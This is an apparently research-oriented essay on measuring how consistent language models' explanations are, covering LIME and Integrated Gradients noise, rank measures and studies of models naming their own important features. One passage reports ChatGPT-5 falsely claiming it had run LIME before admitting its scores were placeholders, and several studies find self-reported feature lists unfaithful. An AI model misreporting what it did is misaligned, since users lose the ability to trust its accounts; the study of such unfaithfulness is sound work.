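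A paper that reports a gap should therefore also report k and the standard deviation of the scores within a question. Otherwise a model could seem less consistent in a study with ten explanations per answer than in a study with five, only because the first study sampled more explanations. The standard deviation doesn't grow with k in the same way, so readers can compare it across studies that used the same attribution method, similarity measure and temperature.

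Researchers who have the individual scores can calculate the standard deviation directly instead of estimating it from the gap between the highest and lowest scores. According to SAS, that estimate becomes less efficient as the sample grows, because it uses only the two most extreme values. The usual sample standard deviation is slightly too low on average. With five values, it averages 94 percent of the true figure, according to the University of York table, so researchers who average it over many questions can correct for this by dividing the result by 0.94.

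The gap for a single question is a very rough measure. The same table implies that, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points and five explanations per question, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 10 points across questions. One question could have a gap of 17 points and another a gap of 37 even if the model's explanations were equally variable for both.

### Does Spearman distinguish explanations better?

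Admoni and colleagues argue that Spearman is better than cosine for comparing explanations because it spreads their scores further apart. They ranked the five explanations of each ECQA question by score and plotted the scores at each rank separately. The curves for the five ranks were clearly separate with Spearman but largely overlapped with cosine.

The difference also seems meaningful in their example heatmaps, where better-scored explanations put weight on relevant phrases such as "eastern coast" or "board room", while worse-scored ones often rely on irrelevant words. When they trained models to prefer explanations with high Spearman scores, cosine scores also rose, which would be surprising if Spearman measured only noise.

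The wide spread is much weaker evidence. Multiplying every cosine score by 27 would make its gap on ECQA about as large as Spearman's, but it wouldn't help tell a good explanation from a bad one. The size of the gap matters relative to how much the scores would change if someone repeated the measurement on the same texts, because a noisier score also has a wider spread.

The separate curves are not good evidence either, because sorting produces them automatically. Suppose a computer drew five random numbers for every question from the same normal distribution and sorted them. On average, the highest would be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the lowest 1.16 below it. The plot would have five separate curves even though the numbers had nothing to do with the explanations.

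The cosine curves probably overlap, even though sorting separates the scores, because cosine differs so much between questions. Suppose the explanations of one question have cosines from 4 to 5 and those of another have cosines from 12 to 13. The order within each question is clear, but the worst score for the second is higher than the best score for the first, so the curves overlap when the plot combines them. The published figures suggest that this happened. If Admoni and colleagues' margins of error are standard errors, the average cosine of a question has a standard deviation of about 4 points on ECQA, while the gap within a question is only about 1 point. The overlap therefore doesn't show that cosine fails to distinguish the explanations of one question.

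Spearman also has a weakness, because it counts every word equally. Swapping the two least important words of a question changes the score as much as swapping the two most important ones. Suppose a question has 60 tokens, and the same five matter most, in the same order, for the answer and all of its explanations. The other 55 barely matter, and their order is random each time. These explanations all match the answer very well by any ordinary standard, but their Spearman scores would average only about 23, with a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the gap for five explanations would be about 24. The 3B model's actual results on ECQA are close to this, with an average of 22.28 and a gap of 24.89.

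PSCB can't be exactly like this imaginary case, because cosine would be high if the most important words matched, and the 3B model's average cosine on ECQA was only 1.65. But the case shows that a gap of 25 points can come entirely from words that hardly matter.

The cosine scores hint that small attribution scores cause much of the variation in PSCB as well. If the attribution vectors for the five explanations of a 60-token question pointed in unrelated directions, their cosines with the answer would have a standard deviation of about 13 points. On ECQA, the 8B model's standard deviation is about 0.4 points. The most likely reason is that the largest attribution scores hardly change from one explanation to the next, even though they don't match the answer's largest scores very well. Parcalabescu and Frank drew a similar conclusion from the stability of CC-SHAP, which they considered a strength,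 whereas Admoni and colleagues treat the same stability in cosine scores as a defect. A stable score is correct if the explanations rest on nearly the same words, but otherwise it hides a real difference.

Direct evidence from another field shows that ranks can change a lot when attribution scores change only a little. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. They ran Kernel SHAP five times on the same model and borrower, each time with a different random sample of the data it uses to fill in hidden features. They compared the disagreement between each pair of runs with a threshold based on how much randomly generated attributions would disagree. Almost no pairs exceeded the threshold when disagreement was measured by the distance between attribution vectors,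 but 49 percent did for one neural network on a large credit dataset when it was measured by which three features ranked highest. The top feature differed in 43 percent of the pairs.

Hwang and colleagues think this happens because many features have similar scores, so small changes can reorder them. On two smaller datasets, though, the most important feature stayed in first place in about 96 percent of the runs. The thresholds for distance and for ranks also come from different random models, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. These tables had only 8 to 16 features, while a question has dozens of tokens, many with scores close to zero, so random changes can alter the order in far more ways.

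Hwang and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should avoid ranks. People usually read attributions as a list of the most important features, so a change at the top matters to them, and a distance measure can miss it. Unlike Spearman, two of their measures focus on the top of the list. One counts how many of the top three features two lists share. The other, rank-biased overlap, compares the whole lists but gives more weight to the top. Either could be a useful addition to PSCB, because reshuffling unimportant words would affect it much less than it affects Spearman.

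Another way to test the scores is to check whether a different attribution method ranks the same explanations highest. Admoni and colleagues compared how LIME and Integrated Gradients ranked the five explanations for each of 10,880 ECQA questions. The two methods gave the same top explanation about 20 percent of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60 percent. Chance would produce the same figures, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. Two random orderings of five explanations have the same first item one time in five, and any explanation has a three in five chance of being in a random top three. So even when the gap between the best and worst explanations is wide, which one scores best can depend on the attribution method.

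## Checking how much of the gap is measurement noise

LIME and Integrated Gradients may disagree about the best explanation because they measure different things, or because LIME's scores depend heavily on chance. It would help to know how often two LIME runs on the same five explanations give the same best one. Admoni and colleagues ran LIME only once per text, so their data can't show this. But other researchers have repeated attributions, and the published figures for PSCB allow rough estimates.

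### Why identical explanations get different scores

If a model wrote exactly the same explanation five times, the real gap between the best and the worst would be zero. But LIME would hide different random sets of tokens for each copy, so the copies would get slightly different attribution vectors and scores, and sorting them would still produce a "best" and a "worst" explanation.

In the earlier example with three words, LIME gave "sails" 2 points, "windy" 3 and "sea" 1 when it used all eight combinations of visible words. Now suppose it tries only four combinations per run. One run draws no words, "sails" alone, "windy" alone and all three words. Fitting these four log-probabilities gives 1 point for "sails", 2 for "windy" and 3 for "sea". Another run draws all three words and each pair of words, which gives 3 for "sails", 4 for "windy" and 1 for "sea". "Sea" goes from the most important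 word to the least important, although the model and the text are the same.

The two runs differ because "sails" and "windy" add 2 points only when both are visible. In the run that favours "sea", those two words appear together only when "sea" is also visible, so "sea" gets the credit. If each word had a fixed effect, both runs would give the same points. LIME is therefore noisier when the words' effects depend on each other.

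*Regional Explanations* (2026) lists this variation among LIME's known weaknesses. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, includes repeated runs in its catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations and notes that only methods with random steps need them. Integrated Gradients has no random steps, so it doesn't need repeated runs.

LIME's explanations can vary greatly between runs. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) reran several attribution methods on three detectors and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. LIME scored 0.136. A version of Shapley values without random sampling gave identical results for two of the detectors, while the third detector's own output varied. PSCB used different models, texts and settings,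 so its LIME runs could be much more stable than this, or less stable.

*LIME-LLM* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the garbled text that random hiding produces. It uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent alternatives, which gave more stable attributions than random hiding.

### Repeated runs in other studies

Hwang and colleagues show how much estimator noise can change the explanation of a single prediction. A model gave an applicant in a German credit dataset a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk. In one run of Kernel SHAP, the most important features were the size of the loan, its duration and the applicant's existing credits. In another, they were savings, the checking account and credit history. Over five runs, no two runs had the same top three, and existing credits ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th. This case is extreme; for the median applicant in that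 dataset, the same three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

Kernel SHAP has two sources of randomness. When there are too many combinations of features to try, it picks some at random. It also fills in the hidden features with values from randomly chosen rows of the training data, 100 rows in the main experiments. On the large credit dataset, using 1,600 rows instead reduced the share of pairs that exceeded the threshold for the top three features from 49 percent to 19 percent.

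The smaller datasets help separate the two sources. The diabetes dataset had eight features, so Kernel SHAP could try all 256 combinations. When it also used all 313 training rows, the share of pairs above the threshold fell to about zero. The German credit dataset had 16 features, and Kernel SHAP tried at most 1,024 of the 65,536 combinations. Even with all 790 training rows, about 9 to 13 percent of pairs for the two neural networks still had different top three features under three of the four ways of choosing rows.

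Since every run then used the same rows, the remaining disagreement probably came from the random combinations. PSCB's LIME runs have the same kind of noise and fewer samples to reduce it. Kernel SHAP used 64 combinations per feature on the German data, while 500 samples give LIME about eight per token for a 60-token question.

Repeatable results can still be wrong. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the random rows with 100 representative ones found by clustering, and repeated runs then agreed closely. But on the large credit dataset, the top three features in 78 to 90 percent of these results differed too much from the top three based on all the training rows. For a decision tree, the figure was 89 percent, compared with 6 percent with random rows.

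In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) ran their attribution method, gSMILE, ten times on the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", using 64 damaged versions of it per run. gSMILE resembles LIME but compares the texts that a model generates from damaged prompts, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities. The standard deviation of the attribution scores across runs was 0.0046 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 0.0331 for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and 0.0663 for the 70B version of Llama 3.1.

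Whether 0.0663 is large depends on how far apart the words' scores are. If the true scores of two words differ by 0.05 and the noise follows a normal distribution, a single run would put them in the wrong order about 30 percent of the time for Llama, but almost never for GPT-3.5.

These figures come from one six-word prompt, which has only 64 combinations of visible words. A longer prompt would probably give noisier scores with the same number of samples. gSMILE also has the model write new texts, so some of the variation may come from the model's sampling.

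### When the model's output varies too

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, studied how this second kind of randomness affects Shapley values. Shapley values normally add up to the total effect of showing all the features, which was 6 in the three-word example. Naudot and colleagues proved that this rule can fail when the model generates a new output every time the calculation needs one.

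Suppose a model suggests a diagnosis based on two symptoms, fever and a cough. We score each output from 0 to 1 by how similar it is to the diagnosis the model gave when it saw both symptoms. The score is 0 with no symptoms, 0.3 with only the cough and 1 with both. With only the fever, the output varies, so the score is sometimes 0.4 and sometimes 0.6.

The calculation needs the fever-only score twice, to find what the fever adds to nothing and what the cough adds to the fever. If the model's output scores 0.4 the first time and 0.6 the second, the Shapley values are

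fever: ½ (0.4 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.3) = 0.55

cough: ½ (0.3 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.35

The attributions add up to 0.9 instead of 1. The calculation adds the fever-only score once and subtracts it once, so it should cancel out, but the two measurements of that score were different, 0.4 and 0.6.

The rule holds again if the software caches the first output for each combination of symptoms and reuses it. If the cached output for fever alone scores 0.4, the fever gets 0.55 and the cough 0.45. If it scores 0.6, they get 0.65 and 0.35. Both pairs add up to 1, but which pair we get still depends on a random draw. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model seem less random than it is in use. They also considered averaging the scores of several outputs for each combination. This makes the values steadier, but the sum can still be slightly off unless the software also caches the averages.

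PSCB mostly avoids this problem because its LIME runs score a fixed text instead of generating a new one. The same damaged question should give the same log-probability each time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the noise comes from the choice of hidden tokens. But reusing a random seed can conceal that noise, just as caching conceals the model's randomness. Two LIME runs with the same seed hide the same tokens and give the same scores, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that there is no noise.

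### How large the noise in PSCB could be

Unrelated rankings provide a simple yardstick. If two rankings of m tokens have nothing to do with each other, their Spearman correlation is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of

1 / √(m − 1)

For 77 tokens, this is 0.115, or 11.5 points on the scale used here. That equals the standard deviation estimated earlier for the 8B model's explanations on ECQA.

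Admoni and colleagues don't report how many tokens their prompts contain, but we can estimate the number from their template. The fixed wording and the labels of five options take up about 30 tokens. A question of 15 to 20 tokens with very short options would bring the total to 50 to 60 tokens, and the yardstick for that length is 13 to 14 points. Prompts with science questions and longer options could easily reach 77 tokens or more.

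The spread of scores in PSCB is therefore close to what random rankings would produce. So noise could matter, but this doesn't show that it explains the gap, because explanations that really depend on different words can also have unrelated rankings. Those explanations would produce the same spread even if LIME had no noise.

The next thing to estimate is how similar LIME's rankings are when it runs twice on the same text. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this for images of documents by running LIME r times and averaging the Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs:

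c = 2 / (r(r − 1)) × Σ ρ(φ_a, φ_b)

Here φ_a and φ_b are the attribution vectors from two runs, and the sum includes each pair once. The same measure works for tokens. If the attribution vector for the answer stays fixed and the noise is unrelated to it, the noise in an explanation's self-consistency score has a standard deviation of roughly √(1 − c) times the yardstick. With 60 tokens, that standard deviation is about 4 points when c is 0.9 and about 9 points when c is 0.5.

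Both values are possible for PSCB. LIME's noise depends on how well its simple model predicts the log-probabilities. With 60 tokens, 500 samples, equal weights and no penalty, the attribution scores from two runs would have a correlation of about 0.94 if the simple model explained 70 percent of the variation in the log-probabilities, and about 0.45 if it explained 10 percent. Dehghani and colleagues found that their simple models explained about 70 percent for the six-word prompt, which would be reassuring if it also held for longer questions.

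But these correlations are between the scores themselves. Rank correlations can be much lower, because small errors change the order of the words that hardly matter. Noise could therefore account for anything from a few points to nearly all of the spread in PSCB's Spearman scores.

Integrated Gradients provides some evidence that the gap is more than noise. It has no sampling noise, yet its Spearman gap was between 14.6 and 18.4 points in the seven combinations of model and dataset for which Admoni and colleagues report it. Explanations of the same answer therefore differ by this measure. Some of the difference may still come from words that barely matter, or from approximating the integral with only 25 steps. Repeating the measurement would not reveal the approximation error, because it would be the same in every run.

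Subtracting the Integrated Gradients gap of about 15 points from the LIME gap of about 27 doesn't show how much of the LIME gap is noise, because the two methods put scores on different scales, as their very different averages show. The two gaps also come partly from different answers. Admoni and colleagues used a faster version of the models for LIME and the original version for Integrated Gradients, and the 8B model answered 71 percent of ECQA questions correctly with one version and 67 percent with the other.

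### Measuring the noise directly

A better way is to repeat the LIME runs on the same texts and split the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, into noise and real differences. For a random sample of questions, a researcher would:

1. Run LIME several times on the answer and on each of its five explanations, hiding different random tokens each time. One run on all six texts makes up a round.
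2. In each round, score the five explanations against that round's attribution vector for the answer. Then subtract the average of the five scores from each of them.
3. Calculate the variance of each explanation's score across rounds, average it over all explanations and multiply by 5/4. This is the noise variance. (The multiplication is necessary because subtracting the average of five scores removes a fifth of the noise.)
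4. Calculate the variance among the five explanations within each round, average it over all rounds and questions, and subtract the noise variance. The result is the variance that comes from real differences between explanations.

The researcher has to rerun LIME on the answer too, because all five scores depend on the answer's vector. If that vector gives "sea" too much weight by chance, explanations that rest on "sea" will score too high. Rerunning LIME only on the explanations would repeat this error in every round, so the error would look like a real difference. The second step removes errors that raise or lower all five scores equally, because they don't affect the gap.

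Here is an invented example. Suppose the standard deviation among the five explanations is 11.5 points, as estimated for PSCB, and the repeated runs show noise with a standard deviation of 9. The variances are about 132 and 81, which leaves 51 for real differences, a standard deviation of about 7.2. With five explanations, the expected gap is 2.33 times the standard deviation, so the real differences alone would produce a gap of about 17 points instead of 27. Five copies of the same explanation would have a gap of about 21. (The 17 and the 21 don't add up to 27 because variances add up and standard deviations don't.)

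The table repeats this calculation for other amounts of noise. The second column, calculated using the formula with c, shows roughly how similar two LIME rankings of the same 60-token question would be at each noise level.

| Noise, in points | Correlation between runs (c) | Real standard deviation | Gap from real differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 11.5 | 27 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 10.4 | 24 |
| 9 | 0.52 | 7.2 | 17 |
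| 11 | 0.29 | 3.4 | 8 |

Moderate noise adds surprisingly little to the gap. Noise of 5 points is almost half the observed spread, but it adds only 3 points to the gap. Increasing the noise from 9 to 11 points has a much bigger effect.

In this example, 17 points of PSCB's gap would not be due to luck. A noise-free version of LIME would find a larger gap, because random errors in the two vectors being compared also pull their correlation towards zero. If c were 0.52 for both the answer and the explanations, the scores would be only about half as high as without noise. An average of 18 would correspond to about 35 with perfect measurement, and the real differences between explanations would also be about twice as large. Some of the low self-consistency in PSCB could therefore come from noise.

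A researcher can reduce both problems by averaging each text's attribution vectors over several runs before calculating self-consistency scores. Averaging the scores instead would reduce the effect of chance on the gap, but all the scores would still be too low.

With 200 questions and five rounds, the check would require the model to score 3 million texts, about 2 percent of the roughly 129 million estimated for PSCB's LIME runs. That should be enough to estimate the real standard deviation in the example to within about one point. The estimate for a single question would be very unreliable, and the noise variance could even exceed the total variance, so the researcher should average both variances over all the questions before subtracting the noise from the total.

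A rough version of this check needs no new model calls if the researcher saved the hidden tokens and log-probabilities from the original runs. The researcher can split each text's 500 samples in half and fit LIME to each half separately. A fit to 250 samples has about twice the noise variance of a fit to all 500, so the result needs a correction.

New rounds also need new random draws, and it is worth checking that the software produces them. Hwang and colleagues found that the seed setting in Kernel SHAP didn't control all of its internal randomness, so they couldn't attribute all the variation between runs to the choice of rows.

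### Why LIME and Integrated Gradients disagree

Noise in the LIME scores would also cause some disagreement between the two methods. With 9 points of noise, about 39 percent of the variance among the five LIME scores would come from real differences. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two LIME runs would choose the same best explanation about 36 percent of the time, and a single run would choose the truly best one about half the time. So if Integrated Gradients measured the same thing as LIME but had no noise, the two methods should agree about half the time.

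The two methods agreed on the best explanation about 20 percent of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. A correlation of just 0.15 between their scores would have raised that to about 25 percent, so even a weak relationship would have been visible.

Noise alone could explain this only if nearly all the differences between LIME scores were noise. That seems unlikely, because the Llama models that Admoni and colleagues trained on LIME's choices got better LIME scores on test questions. These gains mostly didn't carry over to other attribution methods. Admoni and colleagues take that as evidence that the methods capture different kinds of importance, and they are probably right.

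## When the model names the important features itself

LIME and Integrated Gradients, as PSCB uses them, don't work on models that return only text. A researcher can still ask such a model which parts of the input mattered most, repeat the request several times and compare the replies. Five replies take only five calls to the model, while PSCB's LIME runs scored about 3,000 texts per question.

Comparing the features a model names as important across repeated samples shows how much its explanation of an answer varies. Checking whether any of the explanations is correct requires a separate test.

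### Asking for a list

Researchers can prompt a model to list the few most important features in order, or to score every word. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses both kinds of prompt. In one, the model has to give each word of a question an importance score from 0 to 100, with the scores adding up to 100. In the paper's example, Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the model has to work out how many Steven has. The sample response gives "Jake" 20 points, "Steven" 20 and "peaches" 60, followed by the correct answer, 28. The numbers 11 and 17 get no points, although changing either would change the answer.

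In this prompt, as in most of the studies below, the model gives its answer and its list in one response. Unlike in PSCB, the answer can change between samples, so a researcher who wants to measure only the variation in explanations should compare only lists that came with the same answer.

### Comparing the lists

Suppose we ask a model three times for the three words that mattered most when it answered "windy" to the question about sails, and get these invented lists:

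| Run | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | windy | sails | sea |
| 2 | windy | sea | sails |
| 3 | sails | windy | boat |

The simplest way to compare two lists is by overlap, the share of words they have in common. A stricter measure is the share of positions where the word changed. Tanneru and colleagues measure the reverse, the share of the top k positions that have the same word in both lists.

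A third option is a rank correlation. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of words and checks whether both lists put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when half the pairs of words are in the same order in both lists, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. In the next table, it is calculated using only the words that appear in both lists.

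| Runs | Overlap | Changed positions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | −1 |

The average overlap of 78 percent makes the model look fairly consistent, but 89 percent of the positions changed. Counting positions can exaggerate the difference between lists. If a new word enters at the top and pushes the others down, every position changes, even though most of the words are the same and in the same order. Kendall's tau can understate the difference, because it ignores words that appear in only one list. It works best when the model scores every feature, because then all the lists contain the same features.

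All of these measures count a reworded feature as a new one. If the second list had "wind" instead of "windy", its overlap with the first would fall from three words to two, and all three positions would count as changed.

### How much of the variation is naming

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured how much difference naming makes in two tasks. In the first, a model reads a client profile with 18 fields, such as age, income and financial goals, and recommends one of 13 financial advisors. In the second, it rates how risky a chatbot prompt is, from 1 to 5. Each prompt combines an ordinary request with three or four passages that represent different risks, drawn from eight categories such as profanity or attempts to extract data. Both tasks used 100 synthetic inputs and also required the model to name the three features that influenced it most.

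One version of the instructions let the model name the features in its own words. An otherwise matched version required it to choose from a fixed list of either the 18 client fields or the eight risk categories. Pawar and colleagues repeated the same queries and measured positional instability, the fraction of the three positions whose text changed.

| Task | Own words | Fixed names |
|---|---|---|
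| Advisor recommendation | 0.929 | 0.235 |
| Prompt monitoring | 0.858 | 0.240 |

When models used their own words, nearly all three positions changed on average. With fixed names, an average of only about 0.7 positions changed, as would happen if roughly one repeat in three swapped two features and the rest changed nothing. Naming therefore seems to account for about three quarters of the apparent variation.

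The true share may be somewhat smaller, because a fixed list also limits what a model can name. Without the list, a model might name "enough savings to retire early", which combines several fields, in one sample and only "age" in the next. A fixed list would prevent this real change in content.

Pawar and colleagues don't say how many times they repeated each query. If they counted a position as changed whenever any of the repeats differed, more repeats would give a higher figure, just as more explanations widen the best-worst gap. The number of repeats doesn't matter much if they compared the lists two at a time.

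The models in the main study ran at temperature 0. The repeated queries may have used the same setting, but the lists still differed. Commercial models can vary even at temperature 0, probably because tiny rounding differences sometimes change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model outputs.

### Changing the prompt or the temperature

Rewording the request can change the list of features even when repeating it doesn't. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* by having models decide whether two database records describe the same thing. One example compares a Nikon D850 camera with a Nikon D750. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B did this for ten datasets at temperature 0 and scored how much each field of the records contributed to their decisions.

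Each model received three kinds of prompt. The first only described the task, the second also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third included ten worked examples. Teofili and colleagues ranked the fields by score and compared the rankings from different prompts. For Claude and Llama, Kendall's tau was often between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means that 80 percent of the pairs of fields were in the same order in both rankings, and a tau of 0 means that half were, as expected from random rankings.

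The models' scores for individual words also conflicted with their rankings of whole fields. Teofili and colleagues averaged the word scores in each field and compared the resulting ranking with the model's direct ranking of the fields. The correlations were often close to zero. Part of the mismatch may come from the comparison itself, because an attribution method that tests the model by changing its input also had only modest correlations in the same comparison, averaging between 0.15 and 0.35 depending on the model.

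Their results are less informative about repeated requests with the same prompt. They ran every experiment five times, and their quality measures varied by less than 5 percent. But these measures are averages over whole datasets, so they don't show how much individual lists changed.

*LIFT*, a study of truck safety by Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), has a similar limitation. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to predict from ten variables whether a truck was at high risk of a forward collision. For each high-risk trip, the model then named the variables that contributed most. They measured a variable's importance by counting the trips for which the model named it, and repeated this ten times at each of several temperatures from 1.0 to 0.01.

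At temperature 1.0, the importance of some variables varied so much that their order could change between runs. This happened with variation in the truck's own speed and variation in the speed of surrounding traffic. Lower temperatures made the ranking steadier, but the model also named fewer different variables, so Hu and colleagues chose 0.5 as a compromise. Below 0.6, the rankings were more consistent than those from ten runs of a random forest, a standard prediction method that combines many decision trees. Hu and colleagues show the spread only in plots, so it is hard to compare with the figures from other studies.

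The ranking for the whole dataset can stay steady even when the explanations of individual trips change. Suppose the model names the truck's speed for one trip and the traffic for another, then swaps them in the next run. Both explanations have changed, but each variable still has one mention, so its importance is the same.

### Stable lists can still be wrong

Hu and colleagues also tried the model without the extra training and without the usual prompt summary of research on truck safety. In most runs, it named the same two variables for every high-risk trip. These lists were very stable, but they did not show how one trip differed from another. Without the training, the model also missed 98 percent of the high-risk trips.

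A model might produce such lists by relying on what usually matters, or on what the features' names suggest. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) found signs of this in models that classify financial data. Some models' self-reports gave a feature a positive effect when its Shapley values were strongly negative. Asking for reasons helped only a little. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, it raised the average agreement from 50.0 to 57.2 percent. The study suggests that the self-reports reflect associations with the features' names more than patterns in the data. Since the names don't change between runs, a list based on them could be the same every time and still be wrong.

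Pawar and colleagues tested the lists by changing the inputs. To measure how necessary a client's age was, they replaced it with a very different age, asked for a recommendation three times and counted how often the recommended advisor changed. To test whether age was sufficient, they kept it, marked the other 17 fields as unknown and counted how often the advisor stayed the same. For the risk ratings, they removed one risky passage at a time, or kept only one. These tests don't require probabilities, so they work on closed models, but testing all 18 fields both ways takes 108 calls per client.

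The tests covered eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, but four of them are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning. The table shows the averages. The last column is the share of responses in which at least one feature outside the model's top three scored higher than the lowest-scoring of those three.

| Task | Measure | Correlation with the model's order | A stronger feature left out |
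|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor recommendation | Necessity | 0.349 | 57.6% |
| Advisor recommendation | Sufficiency | 0.354 | 58.1% |
| Prompt monitoring | Necessity | 0.431 | 25.8% |
| Prompt monitoring | Sufficiency | 0.580 | 8.9% |

The correlation with necessity differed widely between models. For prompt monitoring, it was 0.711 for Gemini 3.5 Flash but 0.014 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the order in which Haiku listed the risks was essentially unrelated to how much each risk affected its ratings.

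The 57.6 percent error rate is less bad than it looks, because a list avoids this error only if none of the other 15 fields scores higher than any of the three it names. If no two fields had the same score, three fields picked at random would pass once in 816 tries. The models passed about 42 percent of the time, so their lists contained real information. Each score also comes from only three trials, so one of the 15 other fields can easily score too high by chance. The rates for prompt monitoring are lower partly because there are fewer risks to choose from. A prompt with four risks leaves only one outside the top three.

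The correlations are also limited because the necessity and sufficiency rankings can differ, and no single order can then match both perfectly. Suppose a client's age and financial goals both point to the same advisor. Age alone may be enough to produce the recommendation, but it isn't necessary if changing only the age leaves the recommendation the same. In the advisor task, the correlation between the two rankings of the three named features was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model.

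The size of the change also affects measured necessity. In a separate test with two Claude models, Pawar and colleagues replaced risky passages with others of the same kind, such as one jailbreak attempt with another. The risk named first then had a necessity of only 0.311, compared with 0.706 when the replacement came from a different category. The risks named second and third scored 0.331 and 0.307, so the order of the list no longer reflected their measured necessity.

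The lists were more informative over many responses. In the advisor task, the fields that models named most often also had the most influence on average, with a correlation of 0.903 for necessity. A list can therefore be a reasonable guide to what a model generally relies on, even if it is a poor guide to a particular decision. But lists can mislead even over many responses. In prompt monitoring, models named jailbreak attempts more often than any other risk when they were present, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more.

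More reasoning before the answer seemed to help the model choose features. With GPT-5.4, the share of advisor responses that left out a more sufficient field fell from 76 percent without reasoning to 40 percent at the highest setting. The order of the named features didn't improve as steadily. Pawar and colleagues also tried four prompts that asked the model to check or revise its list, but none consistently brought the order closer to the measured necessity.

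Teofili and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with another test. They removed the highest-scoring features first and measured the area under the curve of the model's accuracy. A smaller area means that accuracy fell faster, so the removed features mattered more. Self-reported scores gave areas between 0.13 and 0.32, while attribution methods that repeatedly change the records and rerun the model gave areas below 0.1. These methods have an advantage because they choose features with much the same kind of experiment as the test. Still, the gap is what we would expect if self-reports often miss the features that matter.

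They also asked each model 20 times how it had calculated its scores. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formulas, but in some responses it acknowledged that the scores were "illustrative placeholders". A model can't run LIME by writing a single response. Llama described a different method from one record to the next. Claude consistently described a simple comparison of the fields and stated that it had not run LIME, but its scores still changed considerably from one kind of prompt to another.

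Self-reports can still save work as a first guess. Teofili and colleagues collected the features that a model named under all three prompts, kept the ones that came up most often and tested only those by changing the records. This worked nearly as well as testing every feature and took as little as a tenth of the computation.

### Attaching an uncertainty to a list

A user who sees only one list could ask the model how far to trust it. Tanneru and colleagues tried this in 2023 with InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 100 questions from each of five datasets of maths and common-sense problems. The models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94.46 percent and was almost always close to 100, so users can't rely on it to tell good explanations from bad ones.

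They measured agreement instead. They either reworded the question in ten ways or sampled five responses to the original question at temperature 1. They then calculated the average share of the top three positions that matched the original list, so a list that kept reappearing got a high score.

For InstructGPT, datasets with higher agreement also had more faithful lists, and Tanneru and colleagues concluded that agreement could serve as a test of faithfulness. The evidence is weaker than it looks because their faithfulness test also measures stability, using the same formula as the agreement test. They replaced the listed words in the question with synonyms, asked the model again and checked whether the synonyms appeared in the same positions on the new list. A model that always listed the first three nouns of a question would do well on both tests, whether or not those nouns affected its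 answer. The comparison also uses averages from only five datasets.

They did use a more independent test for step-by-step reasoning. They cut the reasoning short and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. If it did, that would suggest the missing steps had little influence on the answer. Agreement between samples was associated with faithfulness here too, though not for every dataset.

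Agreement between explanations doesn't seem to be a dependable sign of a correct answer. Tanneru and colleagues report that explanations of correct answers agreed with each other more than explanations of incorrect answers did. However, the first version of their paper includes significance tests for step-by-step explanations, and only 4 of the 20 differences were statistically significant, all for InstructGPT on maths problems. None of the ten differences tested for GPT-3.5 was significant.

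In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Li and Huai (2025) wanted a mathematical guarantee. In their method, the model gives each word of a question a score between 0 and 1. The explanation consists of all words that score at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ includes more words. To choose λ, Li and Huai use questions in which people have marked the words they consider essential.

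For example, suppose the model gives "windy" 0.9, "sails" 0.6, "sea" 0.5 and "boat" 0.2, and people marked "windy" and "sea". With λ at 0.4, the explanation is "windy" and "sails", which misses half of the marked words. With λ at 0.5, it also includes "sea" and misses none. Li and Huai calculate the share of missed words for each of n such questions and choose the smallest λ for which

average share missed ≤ α − (1 − α)/n

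Here α is the share of marked words that the user is willing to miss, and the last term adds a small safety margin because n is limited. If new questions come from the same source as the marked ones, the explanations will on average miss at most a share α of the words that people would mark.

They tested this on medical questions with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With α at 0.45, the explanations had to include at least 55 percent of the marked words on average, and they did. For Gemini on one dataset, the explanations met this requirement with only about three words per question. They also tested an α of 0.8, which requires only 20 percent.

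The guarantee holds however bad the model's scores are, because a low enough threshold includes every word. Bad scores only make the explanations longer, so the length of the explanations is a better indicator of score quality than the guarantee is. The guarantee is also an average over many questions. We can't use it to determine how many of the important words a particular explanation contains, or whether the model would pick the same words if asked again.

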